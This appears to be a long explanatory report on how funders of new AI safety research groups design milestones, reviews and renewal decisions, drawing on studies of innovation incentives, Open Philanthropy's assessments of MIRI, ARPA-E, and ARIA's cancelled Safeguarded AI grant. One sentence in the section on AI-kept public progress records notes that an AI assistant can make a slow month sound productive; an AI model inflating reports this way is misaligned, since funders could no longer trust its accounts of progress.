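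The result for exit payments is weaker than it appears in the table, because the last column leaves out people whom the gate stopped. When Ederer and Manso included them, using their location just after the gate, exit payments no longer had a statistically significant advantage in finding the best location. The increase in early exploration was only just significant.

Players could also pass the gate without exploring. Ederer and Manso write that the harm from the threat depends crucially on this threshold. A funder can set a gate that grantees can pass only by exploring, such as a requirement to run an experiment that could refute their founding idea. The lemonade results are a good argument against a gate that rewards competent work on a familiar problem, but a poor argument against one that requires exploration.

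Results from an hour-long game may not carry over to an organization. The players had no mission or reputation to protect, and they could find out within minutes whether a new location was better. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other universities registered a replication of the study, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, planned to end in April 2026. It covers only the three schemes without a gate, so even a successful replication would not test the finding about termination.

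### Howard Hughes investigators

Better evidence about real research comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists who relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute funds "people, not projects", usually for five years at a time, and lets them change direction. NIH grants typically last three to five years and pay for specified projects. NIH reviewers expect a thorough record of results before they renew a grant.

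The study started with 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and a comparison group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. Dropping people with no close equivalent in the other group left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. The study gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

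On the study's preferred estimates, appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the field's most cited 5% by 55%, and roughly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their topics changed more, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords of their earlier and later papers. The increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers suggests that the investigators took more risks, and is harder to explain if the institute simply picked the best people.

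The institute also reviews its investigators and can end their support. It ended support for 15.5% of them at the first review and for 28% of the rest at the second. Achievements during the previous term clearly affected the second decision but not the first. Investigators who lost support received two more years of money while they looked for another source. The comparison is therefore between late, lenient reviews with transitional funding and earlier, stricter ones. It provides no evidence about funding without such reviews.

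A seed funder would struggle to give grantees as much time. The investigators' output began to pull ahead only four or five years after appointment, and the example organization has money for 18 months. The investigators were also established scientists with university posts and a record of important papers, so generous terms carried less risk for them than they would for two unproven founders.

Money also complicates the comparison, because Howard Hughes investigators had large research budgets. Per dollar, they did not publish more papers than NIH scientists. Azoulay and colleagues argue that extra money alone would not explain the change in topics, but they could not assign appointments at random or fully separate the effect of the terms from that of the resources. Their main measure of success also relies on citations, which are themselves a fairly visible form of credit, so important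 work that other scientists ignored would count as a failure.

### The argument within AI safety

The best-known version of the complaint is *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a post on the LessWrong forum by alignment researcher John Wentworth. He argues that most researchers in the field work on problems they can make progress on, rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

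Wentworth gives an example of two newcomers. Alice spends some months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, finds no way to make progress, and moves to something else. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. He gets modest but tangible results, feels the work is going well, and continues to work and receive funding. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't addressed any problem likely to matter, but that funders can see his progress much more easily than its importance.

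In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker changes behaviour in response to pay, but Wentworth's example doesn't require anyone to change behaviour. Suppose half of a funder's new groups work on hard, obscure problems and half on easier ones, and that 40% of the first half and 80% of the second pass each gate. The groups working on obscure problems make up a third of the survivors after one gate and a fifth after two. The funder would end up with mostly easy research even if every founder were sincere.

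Stopping Alice's grant might still be the right decision. She had no way forward and might not have found one with another six months of pay. The mistake is to treat Bob's results as evidence that his problem is important. A funder can avoid this by judging the problem's importance before the first payment and using the gate only to judge how well the group has worked on it. Wentworth's remedy was mainly to recruit people with stronger technical training, and had little to do with grant terms.

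Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised a related concern in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably not deploy an AI system until it was solved. Work on such a problem may bring deployment forward, leaving less time for problems that leaders do not notice, so on this view it has little value and may even do harm. Dai adds that problems obscure to leaders are likely to be obscure to funders and researchers too, and so to get too little work.

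The argument depends on whether companies and governments would wait to fix a well-known fault before deploying a system. If they would deploy it anyway, fixing the fault prevents harm directly, and a partial solution might also buy time for work on the others. Funders who doubt that companies would wait have much less reason to accept Dai's conclusion about legible problems, although they might still agree that obscure ones are neglected.

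Dai classifies problems as legible or illegible, but milestones usually concern output, and an organization can produce legible output about an illegible problem. An example is a clear paper that makes policymakers understand an obscure danger. Dai considers this kind of explanation almost as good as a solution. A milestone that requires a clear account of a neglected problem would therefore serve Dai's purpose, but one that requires a higher score on a familiar benchmark probably would not.

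### The pressure that remains without milestones

An unconditional grant of $1.2 million delays the main review by only seven months, from the end of month 8 to the renewal decision at the end of month 15, because the founders still need money for month 19. The extra time helps with a difficult project, but the founders know from the start that someone will eventually ask for results. Another funder, who has not followed the work, may rely even more on papers and well-known names than the first one would.

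New recruits and potential collaborators also look for visible work. The choice is partly between a funder's written expectations and expectations that founders have to guess. Founders who don't know what will count may reasonably produce a little of everything that usually impresses people, which could take more time than meeting one well-chosen milestone.

A grant agreement can protect work that is hard to show by stating what the funder will accept, for example that a careful explanation of why an approach failed will count as much as a published paper. It can also limit how many papers the funder will consider. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute asked investigators seeking renewal for only their five most notable papers from the previous five years, although they published 29 on average. Investigators gained little at the review from a sixth paper, so they had less reason to divide good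 work into many small pieces.

This protection works only if the reviewers keep to the agreement. A funder may accept a report on a failed approach under the written terms and still feel more enthusiastic about a group with three papers. Founders will notice if every renewed group has published heavily, regardless of the written terms.

Some work that is easy to show deserves funding. Code that others can rerun helps them find errors, and a good dataset can save many groups from building their own. Founders who say their research is too deep to assess may have made no progress, and a funder who accepts that explanation from everyone cannot tell who has made progress.

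### Founders' accounts and missing measurements

Nobody appears to have measured whether milestones make AI safety organizations choose shallower research. Detailed public accounts by founders who changed their research to suit a funder are also hard to find. The scarcity of these accounts is only weak evidence that such changes are rare, because founders who depend on one or two funders have good reason not to complain about them by name.

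Azoulay and colleagues describe a biologist who resisted this pressure. Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on earlier work and advised Capecchi to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. Capecchi put almost all the effort into the third project anyway, knowing that the funding would end if strong results did not arrive in time. Capecchi got those results, had the grant renewed in 1984, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

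Capecchi made the right choice despite the grant terms, but he risked losing his funding. We are much less likely to hear about scientists who took a similar risk and did lose theirs, and those who followed the reviewers' advice may never have learned what they gave up.

A funder could try to measure the effect by randomly choosing which new organizations receive milestones. If 50% of organizations without milestones worked on obscure problems and only 30% of those with milestones did, a trial would need about 93 organizations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few funders, if any, make that many comparable seed grants in AI safety. A cheaper method would be to have founders write down what they would work on with 18 months of unconditional money before discussing terms. The funder could then compare that plan with the one they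 submit after seeing the milestones, and ask about any work missing from the later plan.

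## Reviewing progress and judging the evidence

In the example, the funder still has to decide on $560,000 when the founders' first six months end. It then has two months to read their work, check it and give an answer. The agreement may give a well-explained failure the same weight as a paper, but whether that happens in practice depends on who reviews the work and what they ask for.

### Two months from report to decision

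The founders should send a short package: the plan for the decisive test as they wrote it in month 2, the result, the code, a page on money and staff, and one or two pieces of work they want the funder to judge. They should add a page on what went wrong and what they would now do differently, because a reader can't learn this from finished work.

In the first three weeks, the two experts read the package and the named researcher reruns the main experiment. The experts question the founders in week 4. In week 5, the grant officer, who handles the grant for the funder, drafts the review. The founders correct facts and answer criticism in week 6. In weeks 7 and 8, a colleague challenges the draft, and the funder decides and pays.

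Some funders already work at this speed. Astralis Foundation allowed eight weeks for a decision, even for applicants it had never dealt with. Brooks announced a grant round on 29 June 2026 and aimed to finish by 28 July, though it capped each grant at $50,000.

The review might take 80 hours: 20 for the officer, eight for each of the two experts, 14 for the rerun and 15 for each of the two founders. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost $12,000, about 2% of the sum at stake.

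### Keeping check-ins candid

A founder who loses a good recruit in month 4 could benefit from the officer's advice, but telling the officer gives them a reason for doubt in month 8. There is little evidence on how much founders hold back, so the possible remedies are based mostly on reasoning.

One remedy is to have someone other than the officer run the check-ins, such as an outside adviser who has no vote and reports only fraud or looming insolvency to the officer. Founders have to believe that the adviser will keep everything else private, which is difficult if the adviser and the officer share an office. The officer also sees less of the organization by missing the check-ins.

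A small funder may do better to keep one person in both roles and write into the agreement that it can end the grant if the founders conceal a serious problem they knew about, but not solely because of a problem they raise at a check-in. Founders then risk more by hiding a problem than by reporting it, at least when it will come out anyway, as a resignation would. Private doubts about the central idea may never come out, so counting a negative result as a pass does more to encourage founders to share them.

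### AISI's monthly reviews

The standard grant agreement for DSIT's *The Alignment Project* provides for a review every month. The recipient reports against agreed measures, which a table in the agreement lists along with how and how often to check them. After considering what the recipient says, the department can do any of the following:

- let the work continue as planned
- increase or reduce the grant
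- redefine the measures
- require remedial work
- recover unspent money
- end the agreement

If it requires remedial work, the recipient submits a plan that names the weak areas, the steps to fix them and a timetable.

The power to redefine measures matters because recipients may not change the funded activities without the department's agreement. If the interpretability group learned in month 3 that its detector didn't work, it could ask at the next monthly review to try something else.

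The terms don't encourage candour, however. Recipients must report any delay or obstruction immediately, and DSIT can declare a default if it considers progress unsatisfactory. It can then suspend or cut payments, or demand repayment of some or all of the grant. If DSIT thinks the problem can be fixed, it must first explain what is wrong and allow reasonable time to put it right. But the agreement's dispute procedure doesn't cover decisions to withhold money or end the grant.

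If each founder spent a day on each monthly report, six reports would take 12 of the pair's roughly 260 working days, or just under 5%. AISI pays monthly in arrears, so it needs a monthly check on the work. A philanthropic funder with a single gate doesn't need one, but it could usefully copy AISI's range of responses between paying in full and stopping.

### How Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016

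The fullest public account of a funder judging AI safety research concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematical foundations of safe AI. MIRI was an established organization that began in 2000 under another name. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year and had more than that in reserve, so being refused a grant would not have closed it. But as with many new groups, very few outsiders could tell whether its research was any good.

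Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. At its request, the selection leaned towards work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Four of the results were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that are impractical to check, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

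Two of the funder's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. The funder also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The remaining result, logical induction, existed only as a talk, and MIRI wanted it kept confidential. One adviser and one officer heard the talk in person and wrote reviews, but no outsider assessed the result.

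Nick Beckstead, the officer in charge, gave the two groups of reviewers different questions. His email to MIRI appears in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. Outside reviewers judged the argument, the novelty, the difficulty, and whether the results improved understanding of their subject. Advisers judged how much the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more of them would reduce the risk from AI. The division was sensible because a professor can see that a proof is easy without knowing whether it matters for safety. A second officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the officers and advisers then met for a full day.

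The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought a bright graduate student might produce the five results in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial, especially if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

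Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000, though it thought a case could be made for any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million. It made the grant mostly for reasons other than the papers. It thought it might be wrong about research that so few people could assess, and MIRI had written about aligning AI with human values long before most others. The grant was also partly meant to recognize the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. A seed funder has even more reason to pay for that time, because a new organization has no staff to spare.

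The funder said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after one year, and it planned a deeper reassessment after two. At the two-year reassessment, it would probably want a stronger and more easily judged case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other new benefit. These criteria were much looser than milestones, but MIRI could learn from them what kinds of evidence might change the funder's mind.

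### MIRI's prediction about the reviewers

Beckstead also asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, estimated an 8% to 25% chance, depending on the paper, that an outside reviewer would call it "good". MIRI added that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, unless they had much more time than planned to discuss the work.

MIRI had reasons to expect this. One of its researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought the most useful safety ideas would be so simple at their core that reviewers would feel they could have thought of them. Soares argued that two of the papers were interesting mainly as a pair. A reviewer who read only one could easily miss this. One paper gave a way to respect the logical relations between mathematical claims, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns in those claims. The simplest methods for each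 were incompatible, and MIRI's attempt to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

If MIRI was right, an unfavourable review was weak evidence. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed by 85% of good groups doing this kind of research and by 95% of poor ones. If a group has a 40% chance of being good, one unimpressed reviewer lowers that chance only to 37%, while one impressed reviewer raises it to 67%.

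A group that had achieved nothing could make the same prediction, so the prediction alone is not evidence of progress. The funder acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative for judging progress. MIRI was also too pessimistic about one paper, on self-referential programs. Soares gave it a 10% chance of a "good" rating from outside reviewers, but its reviewer suggested it was technically impressive work that few computer scientists could do.

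Asking founders to predict how their review will go takes almost no effort, and other funders should do it too. Founders who have predicted a good review can't easily dismiss a bad one afterwards. If they expect a bad review, the funder can ask in advance what evidence would count against them.

### One enthusiastic review, then private research

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, increasing its support sooner than it had planned. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's work. It was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' views, but it now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also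 made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

A funder that keeps looking for an enthusiastic reviewer will often find one, so before acting on one enthusiastic review it should also count the unenthusiastic ones. On the percentages above, if exactly one of ten equally qualified and independent reviewers is enthusiastic, the chance that the group is good is 42%, hardly more than the initial 40%. The 2017 review deserved more weight than that calculation gives it, because the reviewer was unusually well qualified.

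Logical induction was also the only result that no outsider had assessed in 2016. The best work of a six-month-old group may likewise be unfinished when the review starts, so reviewers should hear about it even if there is nothing to read yet.

In November 2018, MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, which left much less to read than a year earlier. MIRI worried that its insights might help others build more powerful AI. It also wanted to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas, and its researchers reported that they thought more freely at retreats where nobody expected to share the results. This is an inside account of the pressure to produce visible work, though the evidence that removing the pressure helped came from MIRI's own researchers.

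The funder's support continued to grow. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a February 2019 grant of $2.65 million over two years, including money added that November. Together with the 2017 grant, this brought annual support to about $2.6 million, five times the 2016 figure. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended another $7.7 million. In its brief published explanations of both grants, it wrote that the basic pros and cons had not changed much and that a committee set the amounts.

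The papers gave the funder some evidence of MIRI's technical skill but little evidence of whether the research mattered. The larger grants relied more on an expert's opinion and on MIRI's history, neither of which a new group is likely to have. We can't tell from this case whether the funder paid too much or too little, because nobody knows what the private research was worth. But a funder can review confidential work, as the adviser and officer did when they heard the talk in 2016. A seed funder should require a similar review before agreeing to fund confidential research.

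### The officer, outside experts or a panel

An officer can learn far more about an organization than an outsider who reads two papers. But after spending 100 hours on a grant, an officer may have trouble admitting that it was a mistake, and founders who get on well with the officer have an advantage. Outside experts are less attached to the grant and better at spotting a weak method, but they rarely know the funder's other options, so they can judge whether the work is good but not whether it deserves $560,000.

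Open Philanthropy used a committee to set MIRI's later grants, in an attempt to rely less on a single officer. In the *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and trusted outside advisers read and discussed the organizations' material. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees and could save some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the allocations. It chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement.

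Open Philanthropy found the right grant sizes hard to judge, felt it was not providing as much oversight as it would like, and believed that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organizations. For these reasons, it ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to permanent teams. It is therefore hard to say whether averaging improved the decisions.

At a gate, panel members can average probabilities instead of amounts of money. Suppose the second tranche is justified only if the example organization has at least a 14% chance of being good, and three members put that chance at 5%, 10% and 45%. Two of the three would stop, but the average is 20%, so the funder should pay. Averaging gives more weight than a majority vote to a member who sees something unusual, which suits a funder that hopes for a few very large successes.

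Averaging a panel's estimates reduces error most when its members make different mistakes. If five members' errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical error by more than half. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, such as the same optimistic briefing, averaging cuts the typical error by less than a quarter. Members should therefore write down their estimates before discussing them. Brooks told a commenter worried about herding that the team behind the June 2026 round had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for that round.

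Panels in a small field also include people with conflicts of interest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve Recommenders across three tracks in 2025. It named nine of them, and two of those, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI, which received the round's largest matching pledge. Any such panel needs a clear rule that members recuse themselves when it discusses their own organization. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform, lets donors defer to evaluators with strong track records, but such a record is hard to establish when it takes years to tell which research helped.

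A full panel is probably excessive for a seed grant of $1.2 million. The officer can write the review, two experts can judge the research, and a colleague who did not recommend the original grant can make the final decision.

### Formal criteria and discretion

In a 2025 series on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the head of an AI policy group argued that AI safety funders need formal criteria because they lack feedback on their grants. Several of these funders had turned the group down. A malaria funder can see whether malaria falls and gradually learn which grants work, but an AI safety funder may never find out. Without written criteria, its staff may drift towards projects that feel familiar, and no one will notice. Applicants also can't plan for a standard they have never seen.

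The proposed remedy is a published list of factors with weights and scores, some of them based on things anyone can count. The series takes its model from grants for homelessness services in the western United States. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the factors that could not be counted. Under the proposal, a funder could depart from the score but would have to explain why in writing.

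Fund managers quoted in the series gave several reasons for keeping their discretion. One thought cost-effectiveness so hard to estimate that funders mostly have to make qualitative judgements. Another said the fund deliberately employs people with different principles. A third worried that grantees would chase the targets, for example by filling their diaries with pointless meetings. The series argues in response that a funder can add a score for the quality of the meetings, and that a good checklist, like those used for restaurant hygiene, is hard to cheat.

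That reply is convincing for apartments and clean kitchens, but much less so for a six-month-old research group, because no count comes close to measuring the value of its work. Adding up points can also hide the most important fact. If the decisive experiment is worth 40 points out of 100, a group that never ran it can still score 60, even though that failure alone would normally justify stopping.

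The group behind the series closed for lack of money, so its head had a strong interest in the question. Most of the examples concern applications for policy work, where a funder must compare very different projects. At a gate, the funder compares one organization's progress with its own plan, so written criteria are easier to draft. The complaint about unexplained decisions is also stronger at a gate, because a group that has worked towards it for six months deserves to know why it failed.

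*Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) describes something in between. It is an internal list of questions for Open Philanthropy's officers that covers, among other things, the grantee's leadership, the grant's size, length and cost-effectiveness, the officer's reservations, and predictions of how the grant will turn out. A seed funder could answer the same questions in writing at every gate, state a probability, and share the reasons with the founders. That would meet most of the demand for openness without treating the answers as a score.

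### Public progress records kept with AI help

Founders with several funders often write the same report several times. Brooks (2026), in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, proposes a public database with a profile for every AI safety organization and project. The team would draft each profile from public sources, and the organization could then take it over and add details such as its runway and fundraising goals. Brooks imagines that within a year or two each group will have an AI assistant that keeps its progress, needs and milestones up to date, and that the platform will flag groups that are running low on money.

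The first grant round tested a simpler version. Most applications were public, three named people reviewed them, and $100,000 of the $1 million was reserved for the best commenters to give away. Grantees had to post quarterly updates and report any other funding they received during the round, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*. People wrote these updates, so the round can't show whether AI assistants would keep reliable records.

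A dated public record would be very useful at a gate because it could prove that the founders described their decisive test before running it. An AI assistant with access to their code and computing bills could also assemble much of the month-6 package in minutes. The record would be less useful as a measure of quality, since an AI assistant can make a slow month sound productive. Founders will also be reluctant to admit in public that they are losing faith in their idea. Brooks lists gaming, popularity contests and harmful public criticism among the possible downsides, and had not yet decided how to handle negative comments. It is probably best to publish facts such as hires, releases and test plans, and to discuss doubts privately.

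AI could also help with the funder's forecasts. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) includes a comment that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting, though the comment was about the chance of a crash in AI company valuations. If they are also good at predicting what a small organization will do, a funder could use one to estimate how likely the organization is to reach each milestone before signing the agreement, instead of relying on its staff's hurried guesses.

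### A sample month-6 review

The hypothetical review below uses the five milestones set out earlier for the interpretability group. Under the agreement, the group is entitled to the second tranche if it runs its decisive test (item 2) and at least one of two experts recommends further funding (item 5).

| Heading | Officer's review of months 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay the second tranche of $560,000, by the end of month 8 |
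| Test plan (item 1) | Passed. The founders wrote it in week 7. The idea would fail unless, on at least one of two unfamiliar models, the detector caught 10 percentage points more false answers than another AI model that simply read them. |
| Result (item 2) | Passed, because any result counts. The detector caught 78% against 74% on one model and 55% against 71% on the other. By the founders' own rule, the idea failed. |
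| Rerun (item 3) | Missed. The researcher could not match the second result until the founders supplied a missing file in month 7. |
| Hiring (item 4) | Passed. One recruit starts in month 7. Another declined because the pay was guaranteed only to the end of month 11. |
| Experts (item 5) | Passed. One recommends further funding and praises the founders' account of why the detector failed. The other finds the new plan vague. |
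| Money | The group spent $228,000 of a planned $240,000. It has $412,000 left, including the wind-down reserve, which is about five months at $80,000 a month. |
| Problems the founders raised | They disagreed for three weeks in month 4 about whether to drop the second model, and told the officer at the time. |
| Reservations | The new plan does not yet include a test that could refute it. |
| Chance that the organization is good | 59% from the percentages agreed for the five items. The officer's own estimate is 35%. |
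| Recommendation | Pay $560,000. Ask for a written test of the new plan by the end of month 9. |
| Founders' reply | They accept the facts but think 35% is too low, because the failed test showed them which part of the detector to replace. |

The two estimates differ because the agreed percentages cover only whether the founders ran the test, while the officer also took into account that the idea failed it. Both are well above 14%, so the recommendation would be the same without the promise. If the officer's estimate had been 10%, the funder would still owe the money. The funder should then say so in its review and write better conditions into its next agreement.

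## Renewing, changing or ending the grant

In the sample review, the officer recommends paying the full $560,000. Funders at a gate have other options besides paying in full or stopping, and they usually find stopping the hardest.

### Six choices

At the end of month 8, the example organization holds its $240,000 wind-down reserve and spends $80,000 a month.

| Choice | What it means for the example organization | When it makes sense |
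|---|---|---|
| Pay as planned | $560,000, which with the reserve lasts to the end of month 18 | The group did what it promised and the work still matters |
| Pay more | $800,000, which with the reserve lasts to the end of month 21 | The review removed the main doubt |
| Pay less | $280,000, which keeps the two founders going alone to the end of month 18 | The founders deserve support but the plan doesn't need a team yet |
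| Extend the time | $80,000 for each month the decision moves back | One particular piece of evidence is late and will arrive soon |
| Change the milestones | No extra money | The group has learned something that makes the old ones pointless |
| Stop | Nothing more, and the reserve pays for closing by the end of month 11 | The chance that the organization is good is below 14% |

A funder can often extend a university project at no extra cost, because the university keeps paying the permanent staff. Extending a grant to a new organization always takes more money, because no other employer pays its staff.

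A funder that reduces a payment should also reduce the work it expects. If it cut the second tranche by 20% and left the plan unchanged, the organization would run out of money about six weeks earlier. When milestones change, the funder should write down the reason and keep it with the old list, so that a colleague who reads the file a year later can tell whether the funder adapted to new evidence or rescued a failing group.

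For phased NIH awards, such as the R61/R33, a researcher applies once for both phases, and NIH staff decide after the first whether to fund the second. They consider the agreed milestones, the agency's priorities and the money available, so meeting every milestone does not guarantee funding for the second phase.

### What ARPA-E's staff do

ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that funds risky energy technology, lets its staff make most of these choices. They can abandon a project, or shrink or expand its budget or timetable, whereas most public research programmes leave a grant alone once it is made. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found from the agency's internal data that staff changed projects frequently, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

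Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects of a similar final size. For example, a project cut from $1.5 million to $1 million is less likely to have anything to show than one planned at $1 million. We would expect this if staff can recognize weak projects, and Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management reduces risk across the agency's portfolio. But the cuts themselves may explain part of the difference. A team that planned for three years and gets two may have spent the first year preparing for work it never reached. It is also impossible to observe what the abandoned projects would have produced.

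The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists three features that help the agency: active project management, a director who sustains its culture, and programme directors with the authority to make their own decisions. The committee had data from only the agency's first six years, and wrote that these features do not ensure success and that an agency without them would not necessarily fail. It also wrote that decisions about innovative work should be less sensitive to performance because measures of innovation are noisy. That advice fits poorly with the finding that staff intervene mostly when a project does badly.

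These studies are not independent. Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the committee, and they later wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) with two of its members. ARPA-E is modelled on DARPA, an older defence research agency that helped to create the internet and GPS. *Funding Breakthrough Research* acknowledges that ARPA-E had not yet had a comparable success. One such success can justify many failures for an agency of this kind, so its short-term outputs are weak evidence of whether its staff stopped the right projects.

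DARPA itself used a harsher method under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001. It made more use of go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. The share of its money going to academic researchers fell by half in the same period. But Tether was also moving the agency towards applied military work, so the milestones may have had little to do with the fall.

A seed funder should be more cautious about cutting a grant than either agency. Many ARPA-E projects belong to universities or established firms, which will survive a cut. The programme directors are also technical specialists who manage their projects closely, while a grant officer at a philanthropic funder may see a grantee only a few times a year.

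### Why funders threaten to stop and then pay

Stopping the example grant would be hard for the officer, who recommended it, has known the founders for months, and would be ending four people's jobs. The $640,000 already paid makes it harder, because stopping would seem to waste that money. The field is also small, so the officer would keep meeting the founders at conferences.

A funder without any of these feelings can still fail to end a grant because of what economists call the soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could go on losing money because their managers expected the government to rescue them. A rescue could be sensible, since finishing a half-built factory may cost less than the finished factory is worth, even if building it was a mistake from the start.

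The same thing happens at the gate, where the threshold for paying has fallen from 30% to 14%. The funder should now keep funding a group with a 20% chance of being good, even though it would not have funded that group in full at the start. Founders who understand this know that the funder would stop only if things went very badly.

Extensions weaken the threat further. Suppose the chance of success has fallen to 10%. The second tranche would cost $560,000 for an expected benefit of $400,000, so the funder should stop. Instead, the officer feels sorry for the founders and pays $240,000 for three more months. At the end of month 11, nobody has learned anything new, so the expected benefit is still $400,000, but the rest of the plan now costs only $320,000. The funder then has a good reason to pay for all of it, which brings the total to $560,000 and the expected loss to $160,000.

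| Extra months paid for | Money still held back | Chance needed to justify continuing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $560,000 | 14% |
| 1 | $480,000 | 12% |
| 2 | $400,000 | 10% |
| 3 | $320,000 | 8% |
| 5 | $160,000 | 4% |

Holding back more money makes the threat to withhold it more believable. If the two hires wait for the decision, the funder still has $760,000 to withhold and would need a 19% chance of success to justify continuing. A funder with more good applicants than money should also compare the second tranche with a new grant. Paying $1.2 million at once to another group like the example returns about $1.33 of expected benefit per dollar. The second tranche needs a 19% chance of success to match that, even with $560,000 held back.

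Some habits of the ARPA agencies may help. Their programme managers usually serve three to five years, so some projects pass to someone who didn't help choose them. The National Academies found that ARPA-E staff practise "constructive confrontation", criticizing one another's ideas without fear of reprisal. Several former programme directors told the Academies' committee that the worst response to a new idea was to leave it unchallenged. The colleague who challenges the officer's draft review could argue for ending the grant at every gate, even when the decision is easy, so that the founders and the officer don't take it as an accusation.

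### How one refusal can close an organization

Other funders often assume that the first funder knows the group best. If they know that it continues any group with at least a 14% chance of being good, they will infer from a refusal that the group's chance is lower. A funder that values the work equally then has no reason to provide the $560,000. A refusal from a patient funder is more damaging than one from a strict funder, because a patient funder stops only the groups it thinks are worst.

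The inference fails if the funder stopped for its own reasons, such as losing a donor or changing strategy. Outsiders can't know this unless someone tells them. The funder can give the founders a short letter to show others, stating which milestones they met, why the money ended, and whether it would consider funding the same people again. Readers can learn something from a favourable letter only if the funder is also willing to write unfavourable ones.

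A second funder sometimes promises in writing to pay only if the first one does, so a refusal by the first cancels both grants. The UK research agency ARIA required this kind of promise from teams competing for its largest AI safety grant.

### ARIA's cancelled £18 million grant

The grant was for a new non-profit that would do the machine learning research in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA started looking for founders in August 2024. It already expected the organization to find at least one other funder before the programme ended (*Request for EOI TA2*, 2024).

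ARIA's first-phase call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 2 April. Up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months planning the organization, with the equivalent of one or two people working full time on each plan. Each team could meet the programme director, David Dalrymple, and the scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, at least twice for about 90 minutes. ARIA would then hold an open competition for a single £18 million grant lasting to the end of 2027. It warned that it might fund nobody if it wasn't confident enough in any team.

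ARIA opened the competition on 25 June, after funding "a handful" of teams. The second-phase call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for 30 to 50 pages, with up to 40 on the organization's mission, legal form, board, security, recruitment and future income, and up to ten on the technical plan. Applicants had to propose their own technical milestones, which ARIA would revise with the winner. They also needed evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million, a fifth of ARIA's sum, if ARIA awarded them the grant. Ideally, they would also include letters from people who had agreed to join if they won.

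Close to the 1 October deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities that the new organization was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple admits that stopping the selection then had not seemed like an option. Then ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

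Until that conversation, ARIA was heading towards a full round of reviews and interviews for a grant it would probably not make. People tend to continue a process that has dates and applicants, even when they no longer expect it to produce anything. This tendency may keep as many poor grants going as sunk costs do.

The decision didn't depend on how well any team had performed. The competition ended over a question that ARIA had already asked applicants. They had to measure what off-the-shelf AI tools could already do, then forecast how those results would improve over two years through their own work and through general progress in AI. Greater general progress would leave less for an £18 million organization to add.

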